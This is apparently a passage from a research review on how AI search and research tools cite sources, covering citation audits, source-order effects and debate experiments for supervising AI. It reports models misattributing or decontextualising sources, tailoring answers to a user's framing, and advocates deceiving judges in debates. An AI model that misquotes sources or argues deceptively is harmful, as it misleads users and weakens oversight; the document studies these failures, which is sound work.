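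GLM-5 gained 30.1 points although it opened counter-evidence almost exactly as often as before, which was in most runs. The instruction must therefore have changed how it used what it read. The gain is larger than the 21.2 points GLM-5 had lost because of the suggestion. Even without a suggestion, GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of runs, and the instruction may have led it to choose one more often. Xiao and Yu did not report the instruction's effect without a wrong suggestion, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came specifically from correcting the user.

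MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. One possible reason is that an agent told to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis will do so even when that hypothesis is right, and these worlds contain three documents that give it reasons to reject the right answer. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they describe the whole comparison as exploratory.

Pagadala and colleagues got less encouraging results when they told models to verify their hypothesis. On nine questions with supplied excerpts, the instruction didn't consistently help and mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The wording may matter, since a model can "verify" an answer by finding more support for it. A model may also ignore instructions like these or follow them superficially, whereas a program could require a search for evidence against the answer.

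### When the sources disagree

Even when an agent finds documents supporting both sides, the order of the results can influence which answer it chooses. Xiao and Yu ran another experiment in which nobody suggested an answer to the agents. The first page of results always showed the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Moving the wrong document from second place to first raised the share of agents that gave that wrong answer by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax). The effect was detectable for nine of the ten models, and Fable 5 had too many missing responses to tell. When the researchers instead supplied all the relevant documents in full, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect, of 7.5 points.

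The agents may have been sensitive to order because they saw so few documents, rather than because they searched. They had only three tool calls, so after one search they could open two documents, and the first page of results offered just one for each answer. The full set contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A model that has all five can follow the majority, but an agent with one source on each side has little besides the order to go on. Many agents reasonably declined to choose, including GLM-5 in 89% of runs, which helps to explain its small effect. MiniMax's behavior is harder to justify, because when the wrong document came first, it gave that document's answer in 66% of the runs where it had also opened a document supporting the right one.

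An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), studied what makes one of two conflicting web pages more persuasive to a model. It collected real pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, then gave a model one extract for "yes" and one for "no" and measured how often its answer agreed with each extract across many pairings. The model agreed more often with extracts closely related to the question. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised an extract's success rate substantially, while scientific references or a neutral tone made little difference or even lowered it.

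The models in that study, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. They also received no web addresses or publication dates, so they had to judge each text mostly on its wording. Still, the result resembles that of the planting test, in which a few matching words could get a text cited over a better source.

Newer experiments name the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They measured the influence of the sources as

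source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where A is the answer in the first table. Subtracting the second probability removes any preference the model already had for that answer. Averaged over thousands of pairs, models preferred information from governments to information from newspapers, and preferred both to information from individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

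This preference looks like a useful defence against bad sources, but it could reverse when the same claim from a less credible source appeared more than once. Websites copy one another, so a false claim can easily appear several times in a set of search results. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

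Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably predict which one it will follow. In 195 comparisons, Schuster and colleagues checked whether models followed the kind of source they called more credible when two kinds disagreed. In 38 of them, the model followed the other kind. Wan and colleagues had earlier found that models' ratings of how convincing an extract was had little to do with how often the models followed it.

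## Audits of search and research tools in use

Auditors of commercial products usually can't control which passages a model reads, as researchers can in an experiment, so they collect finished answers and compare them with the pages cited. A link may be broken or invented, or the page may exist but not support the claim. The page may also be a decontextualised source, meaning that it contains the words the product relied on, but nearby text changes their meaning. Auditors regularly count broken links and unsupported claims, but the best-known audits give no separate figure for passages taken out of context.

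### Four search engines in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four products that write cited answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. In early 2023, each product was given 1,450 questions, including Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Paid annotators read the cited pages and judged whether each citation gave its sentence full, partial or no support. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Results differed widely between products. For example, 89.5% of Bing Chat's citations supported their sentences, compared with 63.6% of YouChat's.

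Liu and colleagues asked annotators to copy out the smallest set of sentences that justified a verdict of support. This probably encouraged annotators to look for a matching passage and stop there, so they could have missed a later paragraph that withdrew the claim. When annotators noticed a contradiction, they gave the citation the same label as one to an irrelevant page.

Text copied out of context could also score well. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences from pages about biological evolution. The citations counted as accurate because the pages contained those statements. Annotators found such answers less useful, and products with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.96). That correlation apparently rests on only four averages, one per product, so it is weak evidence of a general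 trade-off.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Broken links are now rare in reports by leading models. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. A program matched each sentence with its link, fetched the page and checked whether it loaded. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers calibrated the fact-checking by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand. The table shows six of the models.

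| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who only checks that the link opens and the page looks relevant would therefore miss most of the failures. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the verdict was uncertain. A true claim with the wrong link counts the same as a distorted source, so the last column doesn't mean that 61% of GPT-5 Mini's claims were false.

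How the program matched sentences to links may also have lowered the scores. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the link was meant to cover only the last sentence, the model would have failed on the others. The sample size is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 130 questions, but some of the percentages it reports for how often each model produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

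In a second test, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could use its tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic sources stayed high at every limit. The researchers suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of.

The decline looks more like models mixing up which page contained which fact than like cherry-picking. A larger search gives a model more passages that seem to support its claim, so a model that used the extra searches to find convincing citations should have scored higher on this check. The decline could also come partly from the matching rule, if longer searches led to longer reports with fewer links per sentence. A report written after two tool calls probably has few citations, so the high starting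 points may be unreliable. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each figure.

### One-sided answers

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, also measured whether answers present both sides of a question. They put 303 questions to nine public search and research products and reported the results as of August 2025. Of the questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on disputed issues. These leaned towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

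A language model split each answer into statements and compared every statement with the full text of every source the product listed, whether or not the statement cited it. The results form two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In grid C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source, and in grid F it is 1 if the source supports the statement. All other cells are 0. Then

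citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

where the sums run over all cells. Accuracy is the share of citations that hold up. Thoroughness is the share of supporting sources that the answer actually cited. Because grid F includes uncited sources, the researchers could see when a product cited an irrelevant page although another page on its own list supported the statement. They report that the search products often did this. The planting test found something similar when a few copied words drew a citation away from a better source.

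The table shows the five research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search. An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided unless it includes at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources backs it.

| Product | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
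| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements and six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% implies three or four accurate citations per report. Yet the share of unsupported statements implies only about one supported, relevant statement for every six reports. The averages may cover different sets of answers. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. In a check of 100 cases, the judge's verdicts on support had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe as moderate agreement.

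The measure of one-sidedness is also crude. It counts an answer as balanced if a single sentence gives the opposing view, which favors long answers. GPT-5 Deep Research had the lowest rate of one-sided answers in the table and by far the longest answers, averaging 142 statements. A question that asks why something is true invites reasons on one side, and a product that supplies them has arguably done what the user asked.

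When the researchers asked GPT-5 Deep Research why we should ban bottled water, it mostly argued for a ban. When they asked why we should not ban it, it argued against a ban and cited evidence that one at a university had increased plastic waste. It could evidently find material for both positions, so a lack of counter-evidence on the web can't explain the one-sided answers. As with the agents that received a wrong suggestion, the wording of the request seems to have determined which side the user saw.

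### News answers and missing context

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

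| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

The figure for missing context is based on journalists' judgments of whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information and relevant perspectives to avoid being misled. It is not a count of decontextualised sources. Gemini, for instance, answered a question about how long Vladimir Putin had been president using two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy page. The evaluator objected that these sites left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. The answer lacked context because its sources did, even though nothing had been removed from them.

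The EBU found real passages that had lost their context, but it reported them under other headings. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, which was a Czech politician's opinion in an interview. The report lists this under opinion and fact. Perplexity explained people's dislike of Tesla partly from a satirical Radio France column without mentioning that it was satire, which the report treats as a sourcing problem. Copilot also claimed that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006, and the report lists this under accuracy. The 14% for missing context is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of sources taken out of context.

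Gemini's results also heavily influence the sourcing figure. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. It gave no direct links in 42% of answers and often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything that broadcaster had published. The EBU suggests that the request to use particular sources may have prompted this, so ordinary users might see it less often.

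The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with missing context fell from 22% to 13%. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, with some differences in method and in product versions. The evaluators worked for the publishers whose material the assistants used, so they had expert knowledge of the sources but also an interest in the result.

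### Real cases cited for what they do not hold

Court opinions contain many statements that the court does not endorse. Before ruling, a judge summarises what each party argued, what a lower court decided and what an earlier law required. A sentence from one of these summaries can easily look like the ruling.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) used 202 preregistered questions to test three products for lawyers that search legal databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about a third. A fourth evaluator independently applied the written criteria to a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original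 verdict on 85% of them.

Several errors involved real cases. Westlaw's product reported that the court in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had found a federal statute unconstitutional, which the defendant had argued and the court had rejected. It also reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the opinion was describing an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game.

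The two companies' tools sometimes failed even when they had the relevant text. In *Bragg*, the sentence names Linden as the speaker, and Magesh and colleagues point out that the cited passage makes this clear, but the model misread the attribution. *Byrd v. State* fits the definition of a decontextualised source better. Lexis+ AI cited that case for a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land. The opinion describes the law, but the answer left out that the court went on to strike it down.

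An example from Ask Practical Law AI comes down to a single word. The product answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. The article it cited did say that federal law barred them from possessing one, then continued with "However" and explained that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had found the law unconstitutional. (The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, after the test.)

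The rates published by Magesh and colleagues don't measure how often the tools take sources out of context. They judged citations only when the answer was otherwise correct, so an answer that presented a defendant's claim as a ruling would usually count as false, along with simple factual errors. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product after the test, so the rates don't describe what lawyers see today.

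The study also shows that a promise about citations can be accurate and still mislead. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The citation of *Byrd* is consistent with that claim if the claim means only that every link leads to a real document.

### Medical answers

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. SourceCheckup, an automated audit that Wu, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the second. They used a language model to break answers to 800 medical questions into statements and compare each statement with its cited pages. Doctors checked a sample of the model's verdicts. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources.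 For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

The last two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of the answers passed.

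SourceCheckup doesn't establish whether a source suits the user. For example, a page may give a correct drug dose for adults, which an answer then repeats accurately to the parent of a sick child. If the page states the age limit and the answer omits it, the answer uses the page out of context. A checker that compares only the dose with the page would still find a match.

### Google's two explanations

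The best-known public cases involve Google's AI Overviews. In May 2024, after the advice about rocks and glue described earlier, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a post called *AI Overviews: About last week* that errors usually came from misreading the question or a nuance of language on the web, or from a shortage of good information. Hardly any web pages seriously discuss how many rocks to eat, and one page that addressed the question was a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Google said it had since limited the use of satire, humour and user-written posts.

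In her account of the rocks, there was little to retrieve besides the joke, as with the missing page about Red Bull's wings. The article had also been republished away from the Onion's website, where most readers would know from the name that the stories are jokes. Google's filter for satire would have prevented this error if it detected the republished copy, but it would not help with a sentence taken out of context from a serious article.

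The health summaries the Guardian investigated in January 2026 were harder to judge. Besides the liver tests described earlier, the newspaper reported that an AI Overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which a cancer charity said was the opposite of what patients should do. Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites. It said it worked on broader improvements when summaries missed context.

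Google's reply and the experts' criticism can both be right about the liver tests, because a reputable page may give exactly the range in the summary. If that page stated whom the range applies to, the summary removed that limit. Otherwise, the page was already a decontextualised source, and the summary reproduced its omission.

These cases say little about how often such errors occur, because people share the strangest answers and journalists look for harmful ones.

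### What the audits count

The table shows where each type of failure appears in the main audits.

| Audit | Broken or invented links | Unsupported claims | Passages stripped of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No separate figure | Counted | Counted as unsupported if the annotator noticed |
| Onweller and colleagues | Counted | Counted | Counted as unsupported if the judge noticed |
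| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Left out of the support scores | Counted | Counted as unsupported if the judge noticed |
| EBU | Part of the sourcing rating | Part of the sourcing rating | Spread over several ratings |
| Magesh and colleagues | No separate figure | Counted for correct answers | Described in examples |

*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026), a newer proposal, addresses the last column. It proposes checking whether an answer preserves a "material relationship" in its source, as well as whether the citation supports the words. So far, its tests show that the checking program follows its own rules. According to its conclusion, human labels are still needed before anyone can use the program to estimate how often answers omit such relationships.

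### How often people misquote their sources

Human authors also cite papers for claims the papers don't support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical articles with the references cited for them. Of about 32,000 such citations, 16.9% were wrong in some way, and 8.0% were seriously wrong. The error rate had not clearly improved in recent years.

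The figures for AI products are mostly higher than those for human authors. In the 2023 audit, about 25% of citations did not support their sentence. In *DeepTRACE*, 21–69% of citations failed in the systems listed above, and the commercial models tested by Onweller and colleagues failed on 23–61% of the facts they cited. But the human and AI figures aren't directly comparable. The human figures come from published articles, most of which had been edited and peer reviewed, and the authors chose their own topics. The products answered other people's questions within minutes, and some auditors deliberately chose hard questions. A fairer test would give people and products the same questions and have the same judges check both sets of citations without knowing which was which.

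The human baseline is still useful because it shows that people misuse sources even without a language model or a retrieval system. Researchers with access to whole papers still made serious errors in citing one in twelve of them. It is therefore unreasonable to expect products to make no such errors, although a system that answers millions of questions can spread the same error much further.

### Why an audit cannot explain the choice

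If an auditor finds that a cited page rejects the claim it is supposed to support, the cause could be a misleading excerpt, a misreading of the whole page, a one-sided search or post-rationalisation. All four could produce the same sentence with the same link.

Magesh and colleagues could see slightly more than most auditors because the legal products list the documents they retrieve. From these lists, they inferred that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. A hallucination could have several causes, and the lists didn't show which parts of each document had reached the model. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court, the researchers could not tell whether the excerpt had left out the key information or the model had ignored it.

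The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's product sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product writes a statement first and adds citations in a second pass, while a filter removes cases marked as bad law. If so, the product would have a form of post-rationalisation built in, and the filter would hide the sources of the claims that most need checking. The researchers could not confirm this from outside.

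In some research products, one agent plans, others search and write notes, and another writes the report. Auditors who have the system's internal records can check whether the last agent introduced an error or copied it from a note. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of a report with the plan, the research notes and the list of web addresses that the agents had verified. But each note is only about a page long, and if the agent that wrote it dropped a qualification, a report sentence that agreed with the note would pass. Only a comparison with the original web page would reveal the omission. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from the claim and its citation to the source passage and the reliability of the source.

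Complete records could show that an agent opened only pages that agreed with it, or that it never saw the paragraph with the exception. But only an experiment like those described earlier could show whether the answer would have been different without the cited passage.

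## Experiments with people who judge selected quotations

Readers who don't open a cited page see only the answer and perhaps a few quotes, which the system selected from far more text. Several experiments have put people in this position. They measure how often people reach the right answer from quotes selected by one advocate, and whether it helps to add an opponent who can quote what the first advocate left out.

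In each of these experiments, researchers take a long story, usually old science fiction, and a question about it with one right and one wrong answer. Advocates who have read the story each argue for an assigned answer and support it with short quotes. A judge who hasn't read the story chooses an answer after seeing the arguments and quotes. Because the story is invented, the judge can't know the answer in advance. Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a reading test with a set of hard questions that most people get wrong if they have only 45 seconds with the text.

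The idea comes from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to train AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Irving later worked on GopherCite. The GopherCite and WebGPT papers both suggested debate as a next step. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he told Filan that one quote was never meant to be enough, and that the plan was for models to give several quotes and respond to each other's quotes.

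### What a verbatim check can catch

In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a program highlighted every quote that matched the story word for word and showed its position in the text. Like GopherCite's rule on exact quotes, this stops advocates from inventing evidence but can't detect missing context, because any fragment of the story counts as a match, even one that starts just after the word "not".

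One debater argued for the wrong answer, that a character called McCray had felt excitement. Part of the evidence was the phrase "McCray was surprised", which the debater assembled from three verified quotes. The position numbers show that the debater skipped a word between "was" and "surprised", but the judge couldn't tell from the quotes what that word was.

An alert judge can still use the numbers to spot missing text. Readers don't get this clue from a product that shows a quote without its position. In another session, a single advocate argued for the wrong answer to a question about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to another planet. The judge noticed gaps in the numbering and asked the advocate to fill them. The advocate supplied the words on either side of one gap but left out the words in the middle, which were "hardly anyone wanted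 to become a changeling", until the judge insisted. The judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 35% to 60% after the incomplete reply and to 90% after the full one.

### Quotes from both sides, with the story available

The first experiments found no benefit from the advocates' arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers wrote short arguments and chose one to three excerpts to go with each. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge accepted their argument for a right answer and 50 cents when a judge accepted one for a wrong answer. They didn't see or respond to the opposing argument.

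The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look at the whole story and click an excerpt to jump to its place in the text. The paper reports accuracy for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer.

| What the judge had | Accuracy across the three groups |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and excerpts for both answers | 72.3–74.0% |
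| Story, excerpts and arguments for both answers | 67.7–71.7% |

The excerpts helped, but adding arguments to them did not. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

A rebuttal might have helped, since the arguments didn't respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added one and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless judges were at least 75% sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was significant.

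The researchers reviewed a sample of the writers' rebuttals by hand and found that 85–90% clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. They also noticed that people defending wrong answers sometimes took facts out of context or lied.

These results are weak evidence against debate as a remedy for selective quotation. Even without arguments, the judges had excerpts chosen for both answers and could see each excerpt in context, which is most of what an opponent could offer. The experiments therefore mainly tested whether adding persuasive writing helps.

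### An opponent when the story is hidden

Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters wrote but could question them and decide when to end the debate. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotes. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team.

For comparison, other judges heard from a single advocate, called a consultant. The consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer and could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge received as much material as in a debate.

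Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case. The consultants were told to defend a wrong answer half the time, and AI products aren't, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how often those products mislead people.

The judges gave probabilities, and the researchers scored them with the formula

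score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who answered 50% at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. By this measure, judges who heard a single advocate would have done better to refuse to listen and guess. They were right more often than a coin, but the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily, and they also paid for long sessions.

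Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% compared with 3.5%. Judges in debates did better with less text, so the amount of quoted evidence can't explain their advantage.

The researchers print two sessions about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, had sold weapons to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," which seems to settle the question in favor of the wrong answer.

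In the debate, the opponent quoted a later scene in which the arrested Cubans claim they were framed "by a fat little Russian", and then a line in which Pashkov leaves their invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

The judge who heard only the advocate for the wrong answer asked what evidence an opponent would use. The advocate quoted the Cubans' arrest and stopped just before the line about being framed. The judge then asked for the beginning and end of the story, but neither contained the explanation. After eleven speeches, the judge said that some evidence might be hidden but still gave the wrong answer a probability of 60%.

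Michael and colleagues chose that pair as an illustration, so the argument depends on the overall comparison. The difference between 84% and 74% was only just significant (p = 0.04) and remained so after the researchers allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). They introduced consultancies several months after the debates began, so the mix of participants differed between the two. All 19 participants worked for the university at the time, and six of them were on the research team.

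### Answering a quote with the words that follow it

Another debate contains almost exactly the exchange needed when a source is quoted out of context. The question was about Evelyn, who has infiltrated an enemy compound as a dancer, and Perat, a powerful telepath there. The right answer was that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him, and the wrong one was that he manipulated her after probing her true consciousness.

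1. The debater for the wrong answer quoted a sentence in which Evelyn dances for Perat, who never takes "his probe from her mind". Read alone, this suggests that he knows what she is thinking. A second quote described a strong probe flooding over her brain. The judge, who had started at 50%, put the right answer at 35%.

2. The opponent replied that both quotes were out of context. A few words after the first one, the story continues, "it was not too difficult to elude the probe". The text directly after the second quote lists the artificial memories that Evelyn was feeding to Perat.

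3. The judge wrote that the opponent's case made more sense with more context, and raised the right answer to 75%.

The first quote supported the wrong answer when read alone, but not once the judge saw the text that followed it. The opponent didn't need to find a better source or explain much, because that text already contained the correction.

But the judge still got the question wrong. The debaters then argued about who had killed Evelyn's father. The opponent claimed another woman had done it, and the first debater used quotes about who was on the balcony to show that it was Evelyn. According to Michael and colleagues, the debater with the right answer chose to lie about this. The judge's confidence in the right answer fell to 33% and then to 1%.

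Punishing a debater for lying makes sense if lies usually come from the side that is wrong, and under the original debate proposal, judges were to do so automatically. Here it led the judge to ignore a true correction. A judge who scored each quote separately could have rejected the claim about the killing and still accepted what the context showed about the probe.

### Model debaters

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, with human judges. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was poor at using evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The experiment used a 2023 model, and the researchers expected debate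 to show an advantage over consultancy as models became more persuasive.

Results from 2024 were more favourable. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again used QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't read. With model debaters, human judges reached 88% accuracy and weaker model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had only the question. The judges in that baseline saw no evidence, so the gain combines the effect of seeing any quotes with the effect of having an opponent. Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used model judges on a wider range of tasks. On every task, debate beat a single advocate assigned a side at random. It clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

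*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of having an opponent. It includes two intermediate setups in which the judge, again a model, sees both sides' arguments but the advocates never respond to each other. The judge considers the two cases together in the first setup, while in the second it assesses them separately and the researchers combine the verdicts.

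| What the judge heard | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Two separate advocates, considered together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Two separate advocates, verdicts combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| One advocate | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Hearing a second advocate accounts for nearly all of the improvement on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones. Letting the advocates respond to each other adds 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Judges were about as accurate when each advocate had one turn as when each had two.

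This suggests that much of the benefit comes from showing evidence for both answers, which takes less work than running a debate. Showing both sides would correct a one-sided selection, but it might not correct a quote cut from its context, because an advocate who hasn't seen the quote has no reason to supply the sentence that follows it in the source. The published accuracies don't separate out the questions where the judgment depended on a misleading quote, and replies could matter much more for those.

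Work on debate has continued, for example in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but experiments in which human judges see debaters quote from the open web are hard to find. Michael and colleagues listed web links among the kinds of evidence future debates would need.

### When an opponent isn't enough

An opponent first has to find the missing text. In the story experiments this should have been easy, since both debaters had read the whole story, which averaged about 6,300 tokens. Yet in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. (Only about two dozen debates went wrong, so these percentages are rough.)

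On the web, some faults are harder to expose than others. To expose a decontextualised source, an opponent only has to open the cited document and read around the quote. If the citation shows where the quote came from, this takes about as long in a collection of a million documents as in a collection of ten. To expose a one-sided selection, the opponent has to find a document that the first advocate never mentioned, which could be anywhere. Neither debater can expose post-rationalisation, because they argue about what the sources establish, not how the first model arrived at its answer.

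Michael and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides so that neither debater wins through greater skill. This seems fair when the debate is about a fixed story. When the debaters search the web, two copies of one model may write similar queries and miss the same page, so the judge would see no disagreement about it. Using different models would reduce that risk but bring back the difference in skill.

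The opponent also needs enough space to correct a misleading quotation, because a six-word fragment may take a page of the source to explain. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge asked for the full text of a conversation, and the debater replied that it was too long for the quote limit and sent part of it. That debater was defending the wrong answer, but an honest debater would have faced the same limit.

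Finally, the judge has to recognise which quote matters. In 38% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge missed a clear argument from the debater with the right one. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply, and in another 8%, the judge stopped right after changing sides. Requiring one more round would easily prevent these early endings. Overconfidence is harder to fix, and judges in debates who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

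Science fiction is also an easy subject for judges, in that anyone can understand the sentence about eluding the probe. If a debater cites the chloroquine study from Missci as proof that a related drug cures COVID-19, and the opponent quotes the line showing that the experiment used cells in a laboratory, the judge needs to know why that matters. A related problem arose in earlier debates on physics questions by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, where a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could confidently identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues saw little of this with stories, where the debaters could point to the text.

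The judges in these experiments also started out undecided, with a first estimate between 45% and 55% in 91% of the sessions. Someone who asks a search tool why the moon landing was faked already has an opinion, and the experiments don't show whether such a person would consider the opponent's quote fairly.

### Readers who hear one side

People who use ordinary AI products have no opponent to help them, and a citation can affect their trust before they read it. In the experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated how much they trusted answers that came with no citations, one citation or five. Some of the citations were random. Leaving out the participants' background, the fitted model was

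trust = 8.25 + 0.39 × (has citations) − 0.27 × (citations are random)

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Relevant citations therefore raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by only 0.13, which is the difference between the two effects.

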